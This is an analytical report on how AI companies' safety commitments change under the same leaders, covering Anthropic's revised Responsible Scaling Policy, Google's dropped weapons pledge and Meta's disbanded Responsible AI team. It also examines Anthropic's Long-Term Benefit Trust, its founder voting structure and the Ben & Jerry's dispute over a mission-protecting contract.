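DeepMind's three founders were all still in their jobs when its ethics board lapsed. If that is common, departures can't fully explain what happened at OpenAI. Three other changes add to the cases for comparison in which a commitment's champion stayed. Anthropic gave up a promise to pause, Google gave up a promise about weapons, and Meta broke up a team, each under the same chief executive as when the company made the commitment.

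### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) based the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level pairs dangerous capabilities with the protections they require. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make it hard for criminals and terrorists to steal. Before releasing it, Anthropic had to show that experts couldn't get seriously dangerous help from it.

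Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them faster than it could protect them. It would test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered a warning and the protections weren't ready, training would stop until they were, unless closer study showed that the test had been too cautious. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

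Anthropic wrote in a footnote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for its own to do so. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

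The promise weakened well before 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) points out that the second version of the policy, from October 2024, had a much wider exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its level 3 protections for the first time. That month it also narrowed the level's security standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders (Anthropic 2026). The summary of that month's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic 2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Most people would have taken that as a firm promise, but the exception was in a footnote.

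### What version 3.0 put in its place

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as level 3. Defending its models against theft by well-resourced states is now among the industry recommendations, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

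Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it can too.

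In return, Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself on but describes as "not hard commitments". If a decision to proceed rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. A later revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but does not require it to pause.

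If Anthropic were about to train a highly capable model without adequate protections, and its nearest competitor were six months behind and careless, the 2023 text would require Anthropic to stop. The 2024 text would require it to stop unless six months counted as "imminently". The 2026 text would allow it to continue unless it had clear evidence that nobody would catch up soon, which a six-month lead probably wouldn't provide. In most situations, the default has changed from stopping to continuing.

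### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had acted slowly and that some of the strongest protections might be impossible for a single company to implement. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable state attackers to be "currently not possible".

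Testing had also proved less conclusive than Anthropic expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial with human participants didn't settle the question either. A company that pauses on such evidence will struggle to persuade anyone else to pause too.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped the testing organisation METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he gives a less obvious reason for the change, describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell below the higher thresholds, because crossing one would have obliged the company to stop. He doesn't think his colleagues made unreasonable calls, but he worried about the effect of this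 pressure as models improved. He also doubts that any leading company would pause for long because of a voluntary policy, and he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would.

All seven co-founders were still at Anthropic when the policy changed. Karnofsky, a recent arrival, began pushing for the change in February 2025, but he couldn't have made it alone, because the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes and the board approves them. That officer, co-founder Jared Kaplan, defended the decision to Time, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reported his remarks.

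Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the change to a pressure campaign by the Pentagon, which was in a dispute with Anthropic that February. Karnofsky had already been working on the rewrite for a year, so the dispute probably didn't prompt it, though it could have affected the timing.

### The case against the change

Critics mostly object that Anthropic benefited from a promise it then withdrew. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another and coordinate. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz also quotes an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, rebuking someone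 for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move.

Neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have paused simply because it had once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to drop it, but still wants people who break promises to be held accountable. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because Anthropic hadn't lowered any protection already in place. They still think Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals.

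Anthropic's case is weakest on competition, because the company had already considered careless competitors in 2023 and written that their conduct would not excuse its own. Karnofsky also says that the poor prospects for regulation were "not a very recent update". Anthropic had since learned that tests give unclear answers, which is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but a weaker one to remove the duty to stop. Karnofsky would reply that a company pausing alone on ambiguous evidence looks alarmist and encourages its competitors.

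### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. That June, Sundar Pichai published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated international norms. Pichai said that Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

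In October 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so the principles may not have been the only reason.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. The new principles commit it to developing AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh" the foreseeable risks, with appropriate human oversight and in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In a blog post announcing the change, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should win and work with companies to support national security.

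Human Rights Watch said the decision showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that Google would probably now work on technology that can kill people. Andrew Ng, who helped found Google Brain, said he was glad of the change because American companies should help their country's armed forces.

Pichai was chief executive throughout. Hassabis had also signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. That pledge was narrower than Google's old rule, but it suggests that he had cared about the subject. It is less clear whether the champions of Google's rule had stayed. Google wrote it under pressure from its staff, and some of the protesters, including Meredith Whittaker, one of the best known, had left by 2025. As at the Paris Opera, the original choice may have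 depended on whose support the leaders needed, and by 2025 Google may have felt it needed the protesters' approval less.

### Meta's Responsible AI team

Mark Zuckerberg has run Meta since he founded it as Facebook. He controls a majority of its shareholder votes, so no board or investor can easily overrule him. A change in Meta's commitments therefore can't result from its founder losing power.

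In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had broken up its central team that studied problems such as its algorithms treating different groups unfairly. Most members went to the generative AI product division, which Meta had set up that February, and others went to the group that builds its AI infrastructure. A spokesperson confirmed the move and said the staff would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Meta also argued that they would be closer to the development of its main products. Google made a similar argument the following year when it moved responsibility staff into DeepMind.

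The team's members moved, at least at first, but it isn't publicly known how much of their old work they continued. Someone hired to look for bias in any Meta product may spend the next year preparing one chatbot for release. The team may have had little to lose, however. According to press reports, Meta had cut it earlier in 2023, and it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before putting its ideas into practice.

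Zuckerberg controlled the company throughout, but the team's first leader, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left Facebook around two years before the break-up and later ran OpenAI's Preparedness team. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer who had asked him to start the work, stepped down in 2022. Meta's row in the comparison therefore depends on whether the champion is defined as the founder or the person who built the team.

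### Justified revision or lapse

Defenders of these changes can reply that companies ought to revise commitments that no longer make sense. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that any loosening is bad. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether a commitment survived, since a company can have excellent reasons for ending one. Asking which high-stakes decisions the new arrangement still rules out helps show whether the commitment has ended.

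| | Before | After | What the company still can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Pause whenever protections aren't ready | Keep current protections, and delay only in two narrow situations | Weaken its level 3 protections, or race ahead of competitors it knows to be far behind |
| **Google** | No AI for weapons | Benefits must outweigh risks, within international law | Little that outsiders could name in advance |
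| **Meta** | A central team | Staff spread across product and infrastructure groups | Nothing in public |

By this test, Anthropic's general promise to pause has lapsed, and the policy around it is weaker but still in force. The remaining commitments burden the company. For example, the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons sometimes stop legitimate customers, and many teams have to work to keep them running.

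None of Google's weapons pledge survives. The pledge helped keep the company out of a large military contract, but under the rule that replaced it, Google signed the April 2026 agreement that gave the Pentagon broad use of Gemini. A defender could justify ending the pledge by arguing that a democracy's armed forces should be able to buy such access. At Meta, the team is gone and what happened to its work is unknown.

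How a company changes a commitment is some evidence of whether the revision is in good faith. Anthropic changed its policy before the higher thresholds forced it to choose, published its reasons and took on new reporting duties. Mowshowitz credits it for admitting the change in advance. Google also announced its decision openly but accepted no comparable obligations in return. This doesn't settle the disagreement at Anthropic, because the two sides are partly answering different questions. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who noticed that critics of the revision tend to talk about broken promises, while its defenders tend to talk about consequences. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Engadget, partly agrees with both. He liked the new reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without firm limits persuades itself to accept a little more risk each time.

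### What these cases show about departures

The Anthropic case shows that a major safety commitment can lapse even when its champions stay, so a lapse that follows a departure may well have had another cause.

Departures may still do harm. A founder who stays may defend a commitment for years before giving it up, and may then weaken it less than a successor would. Karnofsky says the rewrite took a year of hard work and that Anthropic could not change the policy whenever it liked. But founders also have the authority to reinterpret their own promises, and colleagues may find it harder to accuse them of betraying the original intention. Both effects could be large, and we can't tell from these cases which is larger.

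These cases also cannot show how often commitments lapse under the leaders who made them. They are included because something changed and journalists noticed, so adding ten more well-known reversals would not make the list more representative.

Estimating a rate would require a list of commitments chosen without knowing their outcomes, such as every published safety commitment in force at the major developers on 1 January 2024, each with a named champion and a clear statement of what it required. Researchers could then record when each champion lost authority and when each commitment changed, and compare how often commitments lapsed in years with and without a champion. Zhu's comparison of policy revisions supplies part of the record of changes. The record of when champions lost authority would be harder to compile because, as the Google and Meta cases show, it isn't always clear who the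 champion was.

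## Anthropic: what its governance documents provide for when founders leave

Anthropic's champions are easier to identify because its legal documents name them. When Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it gave seven co-founders joint control of a majority of general shareholder votes and set conditions under which they lose it. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of the board and should continue to do so after the founders leave. None of the seven had left when the company filed, so the documents are evidence of how Anthropic is designed to work without its founders, but not of how well it would work.

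### A shareholder with no money at stake

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who choose the chief executive. Shareholders can also remove directors, and only shareholders can sue them for failing in their duties. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it argued that these powers push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first, even when a decision could badly harm people who have no dealings with the company. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could weigh the public's interests against profit, but the public could not elect or remove them. Anthropic therefore created the Trust as a new kind of shareholder, with a duty to the public and nothing to gain from a higher share price.

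The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means it serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its aim, the same as in Anthropic's charter, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It holds Class T stock. This stock earns no money and carries no vote on general business, but it lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors and entitles them to notice before the company takes some major steps. The Trust is designed to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic.

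The founders planned something like the Trust from the start, and put an earlier version, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into investment documents in 2021. The committee wasn't due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had law professors and corporate lawyers look for weaknesses. Unlike Abbe's statutes at Zeiss, the Trust's rules came before the practice they describe. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment that it wasn't ready to hold up as an example.

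Anthropic also phased in the trust's powers. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with simple governance and needs more checks as its decisions affect more people. The slow start would also give it time to correct mistakes in the design.

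The trustees don't run the company. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, a spokesperson said in 2023 that the Trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, even once it had chosen most of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports the same limit in the 2026 prospectus. Trustees who lost confidence in the chief executive would have to persuade their appointees on the board to replace him, or replace those appointees with directors who would.

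The trustees also don't set budgets or decide on launches, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. They have a more direct say only over the risk reports that the 2026 safety policy requires them to approve.

The trustees' right to notice of a major stock sale may not give them enough time to act. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the charter that applied before the company went public required Anthropic to tell them five calendar days before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the votes. Trustees with demanding jobs elsewhere would have had less than a week to understand the deal, take legal advice and decide whether to change the board.

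### How the trustees have changed

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the founders have no formal part in choosing later ones. The Trust needs that independence to outlast them. But a trustee who wants another term has to keep the support of the others, which may discourage dissent.

| Trustee | Background | Time on the Trust |
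|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to at least October 2025 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US | 2023 to at least October 2025 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the research organisation RAND | From 2023, gone by October 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety | From 2023, gone by October 2025 |
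| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Joined by October 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of California's Supreme Court, president of the Carnegie Endowment when appointed | Since January 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Joined after October 2025 |

Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment on 21 January, and Anthropic has also announced Bernanke's. Four trustees were serving in October 2025, so if the Trust has kept to five members, at least one of those four has probably left. Shah was still chair a year later.

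The Trust does not seem to have kept its technical expertise in AI safety. Christiano, who has since left, was the only founding trustee known mainly as an AI safety researcher. None of the three later appointees has that background, though Cuéllar has useful experience in AI policy. Yet the October 2026 filing described the trustees' intended expertise as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, the same four fields in the same order as in 2023. If a mix of expertise was part of the original commitment, Anthropic has weakened it.

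How much this matters depends on what the trustees need to know. They mostly choose directors, and experience of how institutions go wrong may help with that more than experience of testing models. They can also ask specialists for advice. But they have to know enough to notice when the company gives an incomplete answer, and to choose a specialist who would point that out. It isn't clear that the board has the knowledge the trustees lack. Its safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Narasimhan does come from an industry that is used to proving a product is safe before selling it.

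The trustees are the first part of Anthropic's governance to go through a generational change. The Trust's legal form did not change, and distinguished people filled the seats. But within about two years, the Trust had lost the founding trustee closest to the problem it was set up to address. This could happen again without anyone breaking a rule, because the trustees can elect whoever they think best.

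### When the trustees' directors became a majority

Narasimhan joined the board on 14 April 2026, and Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. The Trust had earlier appointed Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent. Anthropic had promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the Trust's influence, puts that deadline at September 2027 and agrees only with qualifications that the company has met it.

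On paper Anthropic was more than a year early, but the Trust may have had the right to choose a majority long before it did. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a reference page whose entries an AI model checks against sources, dates the last stage of the phase-in to November 2024. If that is right, the trustees took about 17 months to use the power in full. A careful search for directors takes time, so this needn't mean that they neglected the job or that the company obstructed them. But it would be a reason not to assume that people are using a power just because a charter grants it. The directors the Trust had chosen were also not yet a majority when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026.

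### The founders' share

The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus gave the founders no special share. The company added one in a later amendment, according to a deal lawyer's comparison of seven published drafts in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). By late September, Anthropic was asking existing shareholders to approve the change.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, provides for a single Class F share owned by a company called Founder LLC. The share has no financial rights but carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors outside the Class T seats. Issuing more ordinary shares doesn't dilute that percentage. Founder LLC's first members are the seven co-founders, who decide by majority, so any four can control the vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, often called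 a co-founder, is not a member.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Directors who make up a majority of the board |
| F | Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | General matters, with the other 49.9% |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires it |

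In the filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the founders justify their position by saying that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The practical argument is that a public company can't choose who buys its shares. Anthropic told investors that the structure could make it harder to carry out an unwanted merger or remove directors by a shareholder vote, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report. Without Class F, outside investors could have controlled every general vote from the first day of trading.

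The late addition of Founder LLC makes Anthropic more dependent on its founders than it would have been under the first draft, which gave special power only to the Trust. Founder LLC's authority rests on particular people, so it can't last indefinitely, as the Trust in principle can.

The founders also lack the trustees' financial independence. Each planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering and keep roughly 240 million, according to Financial Express. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to the consumer-finance site Financer. At that price, each founder raised about $280 million and still holds shares worth around $20 billion. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens the personal financial motive, but they still have a financial interest because a higher share price would mean more money for the causes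 they support.

### What ends the founders' control

The founders' control has no fixed end date. The most specific public account of what would end it came a month before the filing, when The Information reported that the founders would keep their 50.1% as long as three of the seven retained a minimum number of shares. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* relays that report without giving the minimum. Reuters later described the filing more loosely, saying that Class F disappears once most of the co-founders are "out of the picture". If three founders are enough, control ends when the fifth drops out, but Reuters' wording could mean that it ends when the fourth does.

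The minimum in the September version also depends on shareholding rather than employment. A founder who resigned but kept enough stock might therefore help to keep Class F in existence, even though, according to Financial Express, only "continuing" founders vote on how to use it. A founder who stayed but gave most of his shares away could fall below the minimum, which is a real possibility given the founders' pledge. But a founder can give shares away and still control their votes. Dario Amodei has irrevocable proxies to vote about 4.6 million shares held by charitable funds. Whether shares like these count towards the minimum would matter a good deal.

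If four of the seven founders leave and the remaining three hold enough shares, Class F survives under the September version of the rule. It still carries 50.1% of the company's general votes, but because the three have one vote each inside Founder LLC, any two of them can now decide how to cast those votes. If a fifth founder then leaves, Class F ends and the founders lose control almost at once. Each founder's ordinary shares carry about 1.6% of all votes, or about 3.2% once Class F no longer takes half of the total. The three founders who together had nearly 55% of the votes would be left with less than 10%.

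A founder's exit can change who controls a vote even while the founders' Class F share is still in force. If the members of Founder LLC can't agree, the share votes in proportion to everyone else's. Seven members who all vote can't tie on a choice between two options, but four can. If the other shareholders then split 60–40, Class F would split 60–40 as well, and outside investors would have decided the question.

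The employees' Class E shares expire together with Class F, according to Mowshowitz. The board then divides into three groups of about equal size, and each director serves for three years. A seven-seat board would have groups of two, two and three. Even if the Trust no longer existed, an investor who bought a majority of the ordinary shares could replace only one group each year, and would need at least two annual elections to win a majority of the seats. Many large American companies have abandoned staggered boards like this because they make directors less answerable to shareholders. Anthropic wants that effect because it slows a takeover by people who don't share its purpose.

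With Class F gone, the Trust would have more power than any other shareholder, and Mowshowitz concludes that it will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. This handover is probably the strongest feature of the design. In the start-ups that the Stanford project followed, control often passed from a departing founder to an outsider chosen by investors, whereas at Anthropic it would pass to an existing body that already knows the directors. But Mowshowitz expects the founders' share to last until well after the time when Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If so, the founders will still be in control when the most important decisions are made, unless illness or a quarrel removes several of them early.

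### When founders and trustees want different directors

If the trustees want to remove a Class T director for neglecting safety, they can do so even if all seven founders want to keep her, because Founder LLC has no vote on Class T seats. If she holds one of the other seats, the founders can keep her even if every trustee and every public shareholder wants her removed.

Since the trustees choose most of the directors, they should also win a longer dispute about the board's direction, but their margin may be thin. Mowshowitz describes the rule for one of the Class T seats as "trickier" than for the rest. On a board of seven, a majority takes at least four directors. If the trustees needed someone else's agreement to fill one of those four seats, they could freely choose only three directors, too few to outvote the others.

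The founders also have some less direct influence. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require its nominating committee to be independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders could overrule the Trust in a serious enough conflict if the employees sided with them. Employees' voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares each has pledged to charity, so those with the most votes will often be early recruits who have a lot of stock and a strong wish to do good with it. They could be the staff most willing to defend the Trust in a dispute over safety, but also the most loyal to the founders who hired them. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board, even though they had no formal votes. Anthropic has given its staff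 a formal role in such a dispute, and it would be rash to assume that they would back the trustees against Dario Amodei.

### Who can change or remove the Trust

In 2023, Anthropic described three ways to change the Trust and its powers. The trustees can agree changes with the board, or with the other shareholders. If the trustees refuse, a large enough majority of shareholders can make changes without them. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and said it was needed because few people get an arrangement like this right at the first attempt. The required majority was to rise as the Trust gained power.

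That majority is usually given as 85% of the voting power, a figure from the charter that applied before the company went public. According to Longterm Wiki's checks, the threshold was 75% until it rose to 85% in November 2025, one year after the phase-in ended. The 75% threshold was one of two routes, and the other relied on majorities of the founders' and investors' shares. The count left out Class T and some non-voting stock.

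The 85% figure may not apply to Anthropic as a public company, because the company rewrote its charter and share classes for the offering, and Reuters' account of the filing gives no percentage. The override by founders and employees that Mowshowitz describes also looks like a different mechanism. Still, it seems clear that the founders now matter more to any such vote. If the rule were still 85% and counted Class F, they would have about 61% of the votes, including those from their ordinary shares. Nobody could reach the threshold without them, and they would need roughly three-fifths of the remaining votes. The Trust would therefore be very secure against investors while the founders supported it, but if they turned against it, they would already hold most of the votes needed to remove it.

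Anthropic has also planned for the Trust losing its special shares, the Class T stock. If those shares disappeared or passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. This protection is limited, because Anthropic itself argued when creating the Trust that a public purpose does little unless someone with the power to remove directors cares about it. Without Class T, the power to elect and remove directors would presumably return to the general shareholders, meaning the founders for as long as Class F lasts and whoever owns the stock after that.

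### Whether the design protects safety work

People worried about the Trust have mostly asked whether it has any real power. The LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that the trustees exist to act against people with enormous financial incentives, so an agreement could easily leave them powerless in practice, even if nobody who wrote it intended that. It also warns, citing OpenAI, that power inside an AI company may not follow its governance documents. The Trust has since gained its board majority, which answers part of the objection. But there is no public record of the trustees removing a director or winning a dispute with management, so it is unclear what would happen if they tried.

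Anthropic argues that its Trust is safer because it is less able to act abruptly than OpenAI's board was. In TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, recalled assuring investors and clients that the OpenAI crisis couldn't happen at Anthropic. OpenAI's directors had no duty to make money for shareholders and could fire the chief executive themselves. Anthropic's directors have duties to shareholders as well as to the company's public purpose, and the trustees have less direct power than the directors. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke to Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, agreed that the company wanted stability but thought a similar crisis was still possible. The features that make a sudden firing less likely would also slow down trustees who had a good reason to act quickly. There are few precedents to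 show which effect matters more. Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission power over investors: Anthropic, OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's.

Mowshowitz's doubt that the Trust is an AI safety body is harder to answer with legal drafting. Anthropic can fairly say that it always meant the trustees to have a range of backgrounds and wanted them to concentrate on extreme events. Such trustees may be very good at noticing fraud or a reckless chief executive. But safety work is more likely to be weakened by a series of reasonable-sounding decisions that each leave slightly less time to test a model or give slightly more of the company's chips to products, and noticing this requires someone who knows what adequate testing would have looked like.

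None of these arrangements sets how much Anthropic must spend on safety, and the Trust's purpose doesn't require a share of computing power, a minimum number of researchers or a particular set of tests. Anthropic would answer that directors need room to adapt, and that the Trust can make sure leaders have an incentive to examine future models for catastrophic risk instead of rushing to be first. This answer has some merit, because OpenAI published a number and its researchers still didn't get the chips. But the Trust has no rule as easy to check as Abbe's requirement for a scientist on the board. After Anthropic's founders leave, the trustees could keep every seat filled and the charter intact while safety's share of the company's resources fell each year.

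Anthropic doesn't claim that its legal structure is enough. Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek account of the prospectus, reports that the company presents its intact founding team as unusual in the industry, but also warns investors that senior departures, competition or very fast growth could pull it away from its mission and damage the culture it relies on. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, most of whom can't have worked closely with any of the seven founders. The Trust's only influence over whether these employees treat safety as part of their own jobs is through the directors it picks and the executives those directors appoint.

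## Legal protections that do not depend on the founders

Anthropic's Trust is new, but other companies have long tried to bind their future leaders. A seller can write the company's purpose into the contract of sale, and a founder can leave the company to a foundation. A regulator can demand promises before approving a deal, and a legislature can impose duties on every company of a certain kind. For each method, it helps to ask what the law protects, who can enforce or change that protection, and what happened when keeping it became expensive.

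| | What it protects | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract** (Ben & Jerry's) | The brand's social mission and integrity | The independent directors, in court | Both sides by agreement, though the owner rewrote the bylaws alone |
| **Foundation ownership** (Novo Nordisk) | Control of the company | The foundation, with its votes | The foundation's board, within its charter and Danish law |
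| **Agreement with regulators** (OpenAI) | The nonprofit's control and a committee's power to halt releases | Two state attorneys general | OpenAI and the attorneys general |
| **State law** (California, New York) | A published safety policy that the company follows | The state | The legislature, or Congress by overriding it |

### A contract: Ben & Jerry's after the sale to Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company. The founders lost control, but Unilever agreed to terms that would keep their social mission going without them. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), gives the most detailed account of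 those terms. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to a later dispute, so he isn't completely detached.

The terms divided power between Unilever and a special board. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled money, staff and operations. The board looked after the social mission, the brand and charitable giving. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. Independent directors held the other nine and chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. They could block any use of the trademark they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity. The company could also ask a court for an injunction if Unilever broke the agreement.

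This worked tolerably for about twenty years, even though the people who made the commitment no longer had any power to defend it. The directors say that when the chief executive proposed closing a Vermont factory in 2008, they objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept it open. The two sides often quarrelled, and the directors sometimes considered suing, but they kept their disputes private. The terms had guaranteed charitable donations for at least ten years, and in 2025 the company's charitable foundation was still receiving about $5 million a year.

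The independent directors, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, wanted to stop sales in the Palestinian territories that Israel occupies, and in July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it wouldn't renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Israeli law barred the licensee from refusing to sell in particular places, so leaving the territories probably meant leaving Israel altogether. The announcement nevertheless said that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The chief executive had ordered that statement included over the directors' objections, and they could do little more than complain to NBC.

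At least six US states then told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. The directors sued Unilever the next month, settled in December, and sued again in November 2024, claiming that it had blocked donations and public statements that the settlement allowed. Unilever denied the claim.

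In 2025 Unilever made more use of the powers it had kept. It replaced the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, which accused Unilever of removing him for supporting the brand's activism (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Unilever also cut off the charitable foundation's money, saying that the trustees had resisted basic oversight. Greenfield resigned in September, complaining that the independence promised in the sale had gone. He had given up control 25 years earlier, so the mission lost no votes when he left, though it did lose a famous supporter.

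Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum rewrote Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting the years they had already served. That removed Mittal and two others at once, and the rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Only the owner's two appointees remained. Magnum has said it will appoint an independent chair, who will then appoint the other independent directors. If it does, those directors will indirectly owe their seats to the company they are meant to be able to resist.

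The courts haven't yet protected the arrangement. In March 2026 the charitable foundation won permission to join the directors' lawsuit, according to Marrow in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum replied that its changes followed the merger agreement and that it was committed to funding the foundation. In August a federal judge dismissed major portions of the suit, as Claims Journal reported in *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The next month Magnum, one side in a bitter dispute, alleged that Mittal had been abusive and discriminatory, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Cohen, who sees more at stake than governance, told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*,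 that the question was whether the company would still "take stands that not everybody agrees with".

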